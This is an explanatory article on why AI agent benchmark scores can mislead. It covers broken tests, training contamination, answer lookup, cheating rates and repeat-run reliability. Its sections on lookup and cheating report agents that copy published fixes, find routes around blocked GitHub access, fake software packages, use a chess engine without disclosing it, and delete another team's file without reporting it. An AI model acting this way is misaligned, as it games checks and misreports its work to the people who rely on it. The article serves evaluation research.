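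The formula S = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)f gives a rough estimate of how test errors affect a score S, where q is the true success rate, r is the share of good solutions that fail, and f is the share of bad solutions that pass. If f is 23% and r is zero, a score of 60% implies a true rate of only 48%, but a score of 99.4%, like Claude Opus 5's, implies 99.2%. The gap is small at high scores because an agent that often wrote bad solutions would fail many of the tests. This reasoning does not hold if bad solutions are concentrated in the tasks with lenient tests, or if most of the tests miss the same subtle errors.

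Estimates of how many real passes are wrong vary widely. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, Rajan confirmed only 12 wrong fixes among 1,344 passing ones (0.9%) from the five highest-scoring models available. Rajan also cites an audit called TestJack, which rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark. The two audits covered different models and used different rules for confirming an error. Rajan required three AI reviews to agree and calls the result a lower bound, so the true figure is probably above 0.9%, but there is little basis for saying by how much.

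### Scoring 80% when 30% of the tasks are broken

The best score on the original SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks were broken, 70% might seem to be the highest possible score.

Some broken tasks are too easy to pass. In OpenAI's audit, the agents put 4.1% of the benchmark in this category, and the engineers put 9.4%. These tasks raise scores, so they shouldn't be counted in the 30% that an agent supposedly can't solve.

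Over-strict tests also reject many correct solutions but accept others. An agent might pass because it chose the expected function name to match similar names in the project, or because it happened to interpret an ambiguous instruction as the original programmer did. In the vuls task, an agent could have removed ".app" just because the result looked neater.

The agent investigation found 27.4% of the tasks broken. This includes 4.1% with lenient tests, and the other 23.3% are over-strict, meaning they tend to fail correct work. An agent that passes every task that isn't over-strict scores 76.7%, so to reach 80.3% it also has to pass about 15% of the over-strict ones. If it passes only 95% of the tasks that aren't over-strict, it has to pass about 32% of the over-strict ones to reach the same score.

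Good guesses may explain some of this, but agents may also have known the reference fix or found it online. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them included a detail from the project's later release notes. A high score on a faulty benchmark can therefore reflect both correct work marked as failing and passes the agent didn't earn, and the total doesn't show how much of each there is.

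### Faults in command-line and customer-service tests

Terminal-Bench has similar problems. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that 28 tasks in version 2.0, about a third, needed repair. In 57% of those, the instructions did not match the checks. In 43%, the task depended on something outside the benchmark that had since changed, such as a website or the version of a software package. Such a task can be sound at release but impossible a year later. In 29%, the task had too little memory or disk space, or a similar problem. The percentages overlap because some tasks had more than one fault.

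τ-bench, from the company Sierra, tests customer service. The agent chats with a simulated customer, looks up and changes records in a database, and has to follow a written company policy. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined its 50 airline tasks. They looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed or that better agents failed relatively often, had two AI models review the failed runs, and then checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 tasks. Nine had answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

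*SABER*, a 2025 Amazon study by Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, had already flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which are also on Kirgis and colleagues' list. The two teams therefore disagree about nine of the 50 tasks, even though both checked by hand. The AI reviewers flagged far more tasks, 35 by GPT-5 and 33 by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Judged against Kirgis and colleagues' list, about a third of GPT-5's flags were false alarms. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, by contrast, the people flagged more tasks than the AI agents did.

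The conflicts with company policy are especially harmful when scores are used to predict how an agent will perform unattended. In several tasks, the expected answer is to cancel a booking that the policy forbids the agent to cancel. An agent that follows the policy gets zero on these tasks, while one that cancels can get a point, even though a real airline would want the agent to refuse.

Kirgis and colleagues also measured how often 13 agents completed the same task five times out of five. The average was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones, which implies a rate of about 1.6% on the 25 faulty ones. That rate is so low partly because the researchers searched for faults among the tasks with the lowest success rates.

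Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the airline test, which cites the Amazon study, says that 24 of the 50 tasks have known issues. It links to separate scores on the other 26. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants every leaderboard to publish a second score that excludes faulty tasks, along with audit results and any hidden requirements in the tests. The second score seems easy to add, since it can be calculated from existing results once an audit has identified the faulty tasks. Newer versions of τ-bench's airline and retail tasks include corrections, according to *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to Southeast Asian languages.

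The newer τ²-bench still marks some correct attempts as failures and some failed attempts as passes. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) compared its verdicts on 112 tasks with those of human experts and found eight false fails and three false passes. In one false fail, a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly answers $708, but the grader requires $1,628, which includes the cancelled flights. In one false pass, a customer wants to return two orders, and the agent transfers the customer to a human without processing either return. The agent passes because the database is unchanged, as the grader requires.

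Across four benchmarks of this type, Vaghasiya and colleagues disagreed with 92 of 496 verdicts, or 18.5%. The experts disagreed most often with LiveMCPBench (30.5% of verdicts), where an AI model writes new marking criteria for each run and then applies them. The rate was 9.8% for τ²-bench, which relies more on fixed checks. The study covered only one agent per benchmark, and the researchers are promoting a benchmark of their own, so the exact ranking deserves some caution. But the results suggest that replacing a rigid script with an AI judge won't necessarily make grading more accurate.

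### Computer-use runs marked as failures

Dong, Ma and colleagues reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures (*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, 2026). Two AI models read each run's full record, including the screenshots. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 runs, including all 74 where the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure.

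They concluded that 23 of the 150 verdicts, or 15.3%, were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. In 16 of these runs, the agent had done the job but the grader had not recognized it. In the other seven, the task was impossible. Five more runs were unclear. The reviewers often disagreed. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, one AI model marked 7.7% of the verdicts wrong and one group of people marked 20.2% wrong.

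The causes varied by benchmark. WebArena, a test of web browsing, failed an agent that had correctly listed five book recommendations. AssistantBench sends agents to the live web, where some ran into a CAPTCHA. On OSWorld, ten of 57 verdicts (17.5%) were wrong. In eight of those cases the scripts rejected valid solutions, and in the other two the task was broken. One task asked the agent to display the battery level on a virtual machine that had no battery. Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among 24 runs on WorkArena, which checks specific records in business software, but the sample is so small that the true rate could still be above 10%.

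Correcting for wrong verdicts raises a high-scoring agent's score only slightly. Claude Fable 5 failed 14% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified. If 14% of those failures were really successes, as in Dong and colleagues' sample, its true success rate would be about 88% instead of 86%. The right correction might be larger, because better agents make fewer mistakes while the faulty scripts stay the same, so wrong verdicts make up a growing share of the remaining failures, as over-strict tests did among the hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified.

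Dong and colleagues reviewed only failures, so their audit can only raise the estimate. Estimating the rate of false passes would require a similar review of runs the benchmarks marked as successes.

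## How much of a score comes from known answers?

An agent that already has the answer can pass even a faultless test without solving the problem. Most coding benchmarks consist of bugs that programmers fixed long ago in public, so a model may have memorized the fix (training contamination) or may look it up during the test (answer lookup). Evaluators can largely prevent lookup by blocking the agent's access to the answers, but they can't remove answers the model learned in training.

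### Fixes remembered from training

OpenAI looked for contamination in SWE-bench Verified by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about its tasks. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the reference fix and the hidden tests. It then had 15 turns to get the tested model to produce details of the task that GPT-5's questions had not mentioned. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information the tested model had revealed, and GPT-5 adapted its approach. A second judge checked the strongest cases to see whether GPT-5 had accidentally given the answer away.

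All three models reproduced reference fixes or exact details for some tasks. GPT-5.2 was given the ID and part of the description of the Django task about a login function that queries the database without a username. It named the right file and function and wrote out the two missing lines. Opus 4.5 reproduced a four-line change to an astronomy library and quoted the programmer's comment word for word. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the description and the fix, including the line numbers.

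These examples prove that the models had seen some of the answers, but not that this raised their scores by much. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks were affected, and a model that produces a fix after 15 turns of questioning might not recall it during an ordinary run.

Recall helps most when the tests require something that the description leaves out. In one of the nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved, the tests require a new option called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django added an option of that name in about version 4.1. Without that memory, it would have had to guess the name.

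Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of fixing a well-described bug unaided. Remembering the fix can add at most 10 percentage points. If the tests require a name that the instructions omit and the agent would guess only 5% of the time, remembering the fix can add up to 95 points. Contamination therefore raises scores most on faulty tasks. When Dan and colleagues added missing requirements to the instructions in SWE-Bench Pro V2, they also removed much of the advantage of having seen the answers.

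### Disguising familiar code

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure how much familiarity contributes to scores. They first revealed each SWE-bench Verified issue to a model piece by piece, without the code, while human experts checked its answers for details it had not been given. Every model they tested showed signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks. That figure includes cases where the model only named the right file or function, which someone who knew the project well might also do. On more than 18% of the tasks, the model recalled part of the actual fix or the tests.

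They then disguised the projects with software that renamed files, classes and functions, reordered the code, rewrote the parts near the bug and reworded the issue, without changing what the program did. After the agent finished, the software translated its patch back and ran the usual tests. GPT-5.4-mini fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, GPT-5.1 from 44.6% to 36.2%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash from 72.8% to 66.8%, so each lost between 8% and 24% of its original passes. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost 14.4 points, but only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage.

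Rewording the issue made almost no difference, while renaming alone lowered the scores of three of the models by between 6.0 and 7.4 points. To test whether strange names make tasks harder for any agent, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. It would have solved four or five fewer if the disguise had lowered its score by the same proportion as before. The result supports their explanation, but the sample is small.

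The experiment does not fully separate general knowledge of a project from memory of a particular fix. Neither helps much with the subscription company's private billing code, so the disguised score is probably the better guide there. Unfamiliar code can also slow an agent down without making it fail. On one Django task, the agent took 37 steps with the original code and 217 with the disguised version, and submitted the same patch both times.

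SWE-Bench Pro seems less contaminated. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of contamination there with its interrogation method, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. But OpenAI tested models from early 2026 or before, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the public fixes are older than the models they evaluated. Their sealed environment rules out most lookup as an explanation for Claude Opus 5's 99.4% score, but the model may still have remembered fixes from its training data.

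### Fixes found during the test

*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes how Poolside, a company that develops coding models, discovered answer lookup. Over a weekend, the score of a model in training jumped by 20% on SWE-Bench Pro, without a similar jump on other benchmarks. It reached about 64%, enough for first place on the leaderboard. The task's copy of the project included changes that programmers had made later, and the agent had found the fix among them. After Poolside removed those changes, agents looked for the fix on GitHub. After it blocked GitHub, they tried web archives and sites that distribute software packages, though not always successfully.

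To measure how common this is, Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, audited Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting in 2026 (Jain, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*). An AI auditor read the records of the model's attempts at all 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks without seeing which had passed. In 57% of the attempts, the model found the fix on the public web and copied it almost exactly, and in 9% it searched the project's later history. The auditor classified 63% of the successful attempts as retrieving the fix instead of working it out.

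An agent with no memory of a task can still find a clue that an answer exists. On one task, the agent tried to reproduce a bug using a copy of the program that was already on the test machine. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

Cursor then sealed the environment by removing the project's history and blocking the internet, apart from approved sources of software packages. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Cursor repeated the comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages:

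| Model and effort setting | Open environment | Sealed environment | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, max | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, max | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

Of these six, Composer 2.5 drops from third place to last when the environment is sealed, and Opus 4.6 rises from last to third. Some agents look up answers far more than others, so lookup distorts comparisons between models. The effort setting also matters, as Opus 4.8 lost 9.1 points at maximum effort and 4.0 at medium.

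Cursor competes with the companies whose models it tested, and Jain recommends private benchmarks such as Cursor's own. But on SWE-Bench Pro, the score of Cursor's own model fell the most, and Cursor says the standard score is not reliable for that model. This makes the audit more believable than if only competitors' models had done badly.

### How many passes depended on lookup

Opus 4.8 still solved 73% of tasks in the sealed run, where the answers were out of reach. Excluding the 63% of its original passes would leave 37% of them, or about 32% of all tasks, which greatly underestimates how many it could solve without the answers.

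The agent passed 87.1% of the tasks, and 63% of those passes involved retrieval, so it passed about 0.63 × 87.1 = 55% of all tasks that way. Sealing the environment lowered the score by 14.1 points. If every lost pass had involved retrieval, then 14.1/55, or roughly a quarter of the retrieved passes, depended on retrieval. In the other three quarters, the agent copied an answer it could have produced anyway, by reasoning or from memory.

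The calculation is approximate because Cursor compared separate runs, and blocking the internet may also have removed access to useful documentation. The auditor could also have misjudged some attempts, which would change the 63% but not the 14-point fall. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable at detecting cheating. Efroni instead plants shortcuts in tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one.

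Scale AI, which created SWE-Bench Pro, got a similar result with a different method. Dan and colleagues report that a frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. The other 114 are 32% of the tasks with copied solutions and about 16% of all 731 tasks. Cursor's corresponding figures were 26% and 14%.

SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the benchmark, blocks sites that host code, hides leftover test files and refines 102 tasks. With leakage blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures, and 15 failures became passes. Some results always change by chance between runs, but about as many should change in each direction, so the net loss of 171 passes is a better estimate of the effect of blocking leakage than 186. If the comparison covered all 731 public tasks, the loss is about 23 points, which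 is larger than Cursor's figure for Opus 4.8 but close to its figure for Composer 2.5.

Looking up answers probably also explains how agents scored so well on the original SWE-Bench Pro despite its over-strict tests. Opus 4.8's sealed score is just below 76.7%, which an agent would get by passing every task except those with over-strict tests. To reach 87.1%, it would also have to pass at least 45% of those tasks, which is much easier with a copy of the reference fix.

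Newer agents may look up fewer answers. When Dan and colleagues left the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted sites that host code in only 32 of 642 attempts, and downloaded the task's own project in 25. The researchers had already removed the project's later history and repaired many instructions, which may partly explain the low numbers. With the network closed, a few agents that could not download a software package made a fake one. Their work passed on the machine they had used but failed in a fresh copy, where the fake package was missing.

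Keeping agents from finding a benchmark's answers is difficult. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) notes that public copies of SWE-Bench Pro tasks could contain later versions of the project even with internet access turned off, and recommends reporting scores from cleaned copies. CAIS found the same problems, so it hid the history and blocked GitHub in its own runs, but it warns that more powerful models may find other ways around these defences.

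### When looking things up is legitimate

Programmers look things up all the time, and their employers expect them to use a published fix for a bug when one exists. Adams and colleagues describe an agent that was given a graphics task, found a small, similar program on its author's website and used it for inspiration. They argue that relating a problem to ones already solved is an important engineering skill, and that blocking all web access would make tests less like real use. Jain agrees that some evaluations should allow broad web access.

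Looking things up invalidates a score when the agent uses a source that would not exist for the work the score is supposed to predict. Documentation, similar programs and discussions of an error message are available for new problems as well as old ones. A finished fix for the exact task is available only because the benchmark's makers chose a problem that had already been solved. Skill at finding such fixes would help the subscription company only if its billing problem were a known fault in an open-source package.

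A user can roughly adjust the score for the share of their tasks, a, that have a published solution the agent could find. If the user's tasks otherwise resemble SWE-Bench Pro, the forecast for Opus 4.8 is (73.0 + 14.1a)%, which is 73.0% if none of the tasks have published solutions and 74.4% if a tenth do. The forecast may be slightly low, because the sealed agent could not consult most of the documentation that an agent at work can.

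Whether an agent has broken a rule also depends on what it was told. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, asked GPT-6 Astra to play chess in a test of "your ability". The model used a chess program in all 20 attempts and never disclosed this in its final output. When Hoang added a definition requiring the moves to come from the model's own thinking, it used the program in none of five attempts. Five attempts is a small sample, but the change from 20 out of 20 is too large to be chance. Although the original instruction was ambiguous, an agent that wins with a chess program and doesn't say so still misleads whoever reads the result.

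Clearer instructions don't always work so well. Adams and colleagues told their model not to copy online solutions or use the project's later history, which reduced the behaviour but didn't end it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and checked all 1,518 attempts individually. Without a warning, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution, so agents honestly solved only 26.1%. The strictest warning, which listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But for four models, a warning led to more cheating.

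The honest rate of 26.1% probably underestimates what the agents can do. Kouremetis did not rerun the tasks in a sealed environment, as Cursor did, and some agents that cheated could presumably have solved the task without cheating.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

The security company Gray Swan measures a broader kind of cheating, in which an agent appears to finish an ordinary task by taking an improper shortcut. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The company keeps the scenarios private to keep them out of training data.

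Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios take place in 11 simulated environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

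The rates differ enormously:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, small differences between models may be due to chance. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it is unclear whether it is better than Gemini 4 Neon. The larger gap between Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 is much harder to attribute to chance. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

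Headline scores don't show this pattern. Gemini 3.8 Flash has the highest rate in the table and solves 94.9% of SWE-Bench Pro V2. A manager choosing an agent to run overnight on shared company systems has good reason to consider the 62.8% as well.

There is also no single rate at which AI agents cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 earlier models on multi-step tasks and found rates between 0% and 13.9%. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. These tests gave different models different opportunities to cheat, so their rates can't be compared directly.

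### From tests to real work

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays the worry that such behaviour will matter more where the stakes are higher. Answer lookup on its own is weak evidence for this, because the agent may just be using the quickest source available. The closer equivalent at work is an agent that passes a check without doing the job. If the subscription company's agent has to get the billing tests to pass by morning, it could write code that gives the right answer only for the customers in the tests.

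Some experiments suggest that a tendency to cheat carries over from one task to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Teams* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier work. Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. A company whose agents read one another's code might have the same problem, although these were experiments with automated checks.

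Jain found that agents tried to retrieve answers more often when told to keep working without stopping, an instruction someone might give an agent before leaving it alone overnight. Test rates could also be too low because models may behave better when they recognize an evaluation. They could be too high because evaluators design scenarios to include a tempting shortcut, and many ordinary tickets have none.

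Users report that AI agents take shortcuts outside tests, but their reports don't show how often. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier labelled 6.0% of them as reward hacking, which means satisfying a check without doing what was intended, and 1.2% as tampering with tests. Destructive actions made up 17.2%, and in 43.4% the agent did more than the user wanted. Nobody has verified the reports, people rarely post about an uneventful job, and the total number of jobs is unknown. The 6.0% is therefore a share of complaints and can't be compared with Gray Swan's share of runs. A direct check would be to count shortcuts in a random sample of real jobs for several models and see whether the models that cheat most in Gray Swan's scenarios also cheat most in those jobs.

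## If an agent succeeds once, will it succeed again?

An agent can solve a task legitimately and then fail it on the next attempt. Its model usually chooses each token partly at random, and small differences in timing or in what appears on the screen can lead it to take different steps. Most headline scores come from a single attempt at each task, so they don't measure how often an agent's result changes between attempts.

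### pass@k and pass^k

Researchers use two measures for repeated attempts. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent has probability p of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then for that task:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A benchmark's figure is the average over its tasks. When k is 1, both measures equal the ordinary success rate.

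Five attempts at each task can tell apart a steady agent, which always solves the same 80 tasks out of 100, and an erratic one, which has an 80% chance on every task:

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |

Real agents fall between these extremes. If the average success rate is S, pass^k is at least S^k and at most S, so an agent that scores 80% could have a pass^5 anywhere from 33% to 80%.

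Suppose the subscription company's agent prepares the invoices every month. The steady agent gets them right every month or wrong every month, and the manager will know which after the first set. The erratic agent has only a 7% chance (0.8^12) of getting through a year without a mistake, and a correct set in January doesn't make a correct set in February any more likely. In general, the chance that an agent will repeat a success is pass^2 divided by pass^1. This is 100% for the steady agent and 80% for the erratic one.

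Evaluators don't know p, so they run each task n times and count the successes, c. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the unbiased estimate of pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The matching estimate of pass^k is C(c, k)/C(n, k). If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, the estimate of pass^5 is 56/252, or 22%. Calculating 0.8^5 instead gives 33%. This shortcut overestimates pass^5 on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the fifth power by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

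### Repeating the OSWorld tasks

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, measured how consistently agents complete tasks in OSWorld. GPT-5, in a harness called Agent S3, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs (pass@10) but only about 36% in all ten (pass^10). The other 42% or so that it solved, it solved in some runs and not in others. It never solved the remaining 22% or so, which probably include some of the faulty tasks that auditors have found in OSWorld.

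In a separate set of three runs, the same agent averaged 57.6%, with a pass^3 of 45.4%. GPT-5 was closer to the steady agent than to the erratic one, whose pass^3 would have been 19%. Dividing GPT-5's pass^3 by its average gives a 79% chance that it would follow one success with two more. The same calculation gives 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 70% for Kimi K2.5.

The researchers then tested three possible causes of the variation: randomness, ambiguous instructions and changes of plan.

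To test how randomness in the model affects repeated success, researchers made three small open models always choose the most likely token and ran them so that identical input gave identical output. The share of tasks completed in all three attempts (pass^3) rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL. Making the agent reuse a plan written in advance brought Qwen3-VL back to 21.9%. Even without randomness in the model, UI-TARS-1.5 had an average success rate of 29.0% but completed only 20.5% of tasks in all three attempts.

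The computer can also vary between runs. In a test of larger models, the researchers changed the desktop's wallpaper, cursor size, dock position, icons and time zone, none of which affected the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's fell less, and the drop could be due to chance. Kimi K2.5's hardly changed.

Ambiguous instructions were a clearer cause. One task was to make Times New Roman the default font. GPT-5 changed the default for the open document, which is a reasonable interpretation, but the grading script checked the default for all future documents. To remove this ambiguity, the researchers had a model read each task's script and add the missing details to the instruction. They corrected 25 of the 361 new instructions by hand because the model had made the task impossible or given away the answer.

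They also tried letting agents retry a failed task up to five times. Some agents learned only that they had failed, while others got an explanation from a simulated user who knew what the script checked. The table shows pass^3 in each case:

| Model | Original instruction | Clarified instruction | Retries without explanation | Retries with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
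| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

Retries helped most when they came with an explanation of what the agent got wrong, but an agent working overnight has nobody to give it one. The manager can still write a clearer instruction before going home.

For the third test, a model compared earlier runs of each task and wrote a plan based on what had worked. After two rounds, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 65.1% and Kimi K2.5's from 38.2% to 42.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 67.3% to 66.2%. The researchers suspect Claude's score fell because it often worked through code, whose effects the comparison missed. A company can also use this method only if someone has checked which earlier runs succeeded.

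Clarifying the instructions helped more consistently than removing randomness, probably because an agent without randomness can still choose the wrong interpretation. If an agent understands "default font" correctly half the time, removing randomness will make it succeed every time or never. A clearer instruction makes the right interpretation more likely on every run. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also suggest that some randomness helps agents adapt when the screen differs slightly from what they expect.

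The comparison is indirect, however, because the researchers tested randomness on small models and clarification on large ones. Some of the clarifications also made up for faults in the benchmark. In one task, the user asked for five addresses, but the script accepted exactly three. When the clarified instruction asked for three, the agent succeeded in all three runs, after failing all three with the original instruction. A company can't expect gains of that kind from writing clearer task instructions.

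### Twelve measures of reliability

An employer would expect a reliable worker to do more than repeat a success under identical conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues developed twelve metrics from four dimensions of reliability used in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest released in May 2026. The tasks were 165 questions from GAIA, which requires web browsing and work with files, and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench in which Cuadron and colleagues had found no errors.

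Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed the format of the data. The table summarizes the metrics and how newer models compare with older ones:

| Dimension | What the metrics cover | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether outcomes, types of action, order of actions and costs stay the same between runs | Little improvement |
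| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instruction | Already near the maximum for tools and formats; modest and uneven gains for rewording |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and the Brier score, which combines them | Better calibration; discrimination better on τ-bench but flat or worse on GAIA |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are | Fewer violations |

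Outcome consistency is the average of (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks, where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs gets (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 for that task. Three successes give 0.04. Five successes give 1, and so do zero, because failing every time is also consistent. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent answers 16.7% of tasks correctly and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while an agent with 50.3% accuracy has only 0.55.

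With only five runs, the metric also makes agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score zero, but five runs can't split evenly and sometimes split 4–1 or 5–0, so it would score 0.2 on average. The erratic agent described earlier would average 0.49 instead of 0.36. Princeton says the formula is meant to describe the observed runs, not to estimate an underlying rate. The formula replaced an earlier version that wrongly gave zero to every task with mixed results.

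Calibration and discrimination both concern how confident an agent is in its own work. When a well-calibrated agent reports 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. An agent with good discrimination is more confident about its successes than about its failures. Discrimination is more useful to the subscription company's manager, because an agent that could pick out its likely mistakes could hold those jobs until morning. An agent that is right 80% of the time could be well calibrated by reporting 80% confidence in every job, but that wouldn't identify which jobs to hold.

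The discrimination score is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. The most accurate agent in the tracker, at 80.0%, scores only 0.54, and the best score is 0.75. The agents rated their own confidence after finishing, and another method might separate successes from failures better.

The safety results are more encouraging, although an AI model judged the violations. Newer models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and serious violations were rare. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, the errors the subscription company is worried about.

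Rabanser and colleagues also average consistency, predictability and robustness into an overall score. They conclude that over two years, accuracy improved greatly but reliability improved only slightly, mostly on τ-bench. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

The overall score is weak evidence for this conclusion because all 15 agents already score at least 0.84 for robustness, which leaves that part of the average little room to rise. The separate results for consistency and discrimination are better evidence. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends the same measures but keeps them separate, and the tester sets a minimum acceptable result for each before the runs.

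### What an average hides

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because good behaviour in 99% of cases could hide a catastrophe in the other 1%. Averages of ordinary performance can hide failures in the same way. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026), agents had to download trade records from a deliberately unreliable service, remove the duplicates and submit the rest. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with 1 for exactly the right set of records. Each model did ten versions of each of five tasks, or 50 runs.

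The researchers reported the lowest score and the average of the worst fifth of runs, a measure that comes from finance, where it is called conditional value at risk. They also reported the share of runs that scored at least 0.9. GPT-5 and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had nearly the same average but very different bad days:

| | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.930 | 0.924 |
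| Average of the worst fifth of runs | 0.720 | 0.799 |
| Lowest score | 0.00 | 0.787 |
| Runs scoring at least 0.9 | 72% | 60% |

Which model is better depends on the consequences of a mistake. Haiku is the safer choice if missing a fifth of the records is a nuisance but missing all of them is a disaster. If any result below 0.9 is useless, GPT-5 is better because it reaches that level more often.

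A bad run can have a simple cause. GPT-4o, an older model, sometimes scored zero on the task with duplicates, so the researchers ran it 30 more times. It succeeded in 14 of those runs. It had changed a page number that was off by one in every successful run and in none of the failed ones. A developer could probably fix this in the harness, but someone looking only at the average score would not notice the problem.

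The lowest score in 50 runs is only an upper bound on the true worst case, since more runs can lower it but never raise it. Even if none of the 50 runs ends in disaster, the true rate of disasters could be as high as 6%. The study also covers only one narrow kind of work.

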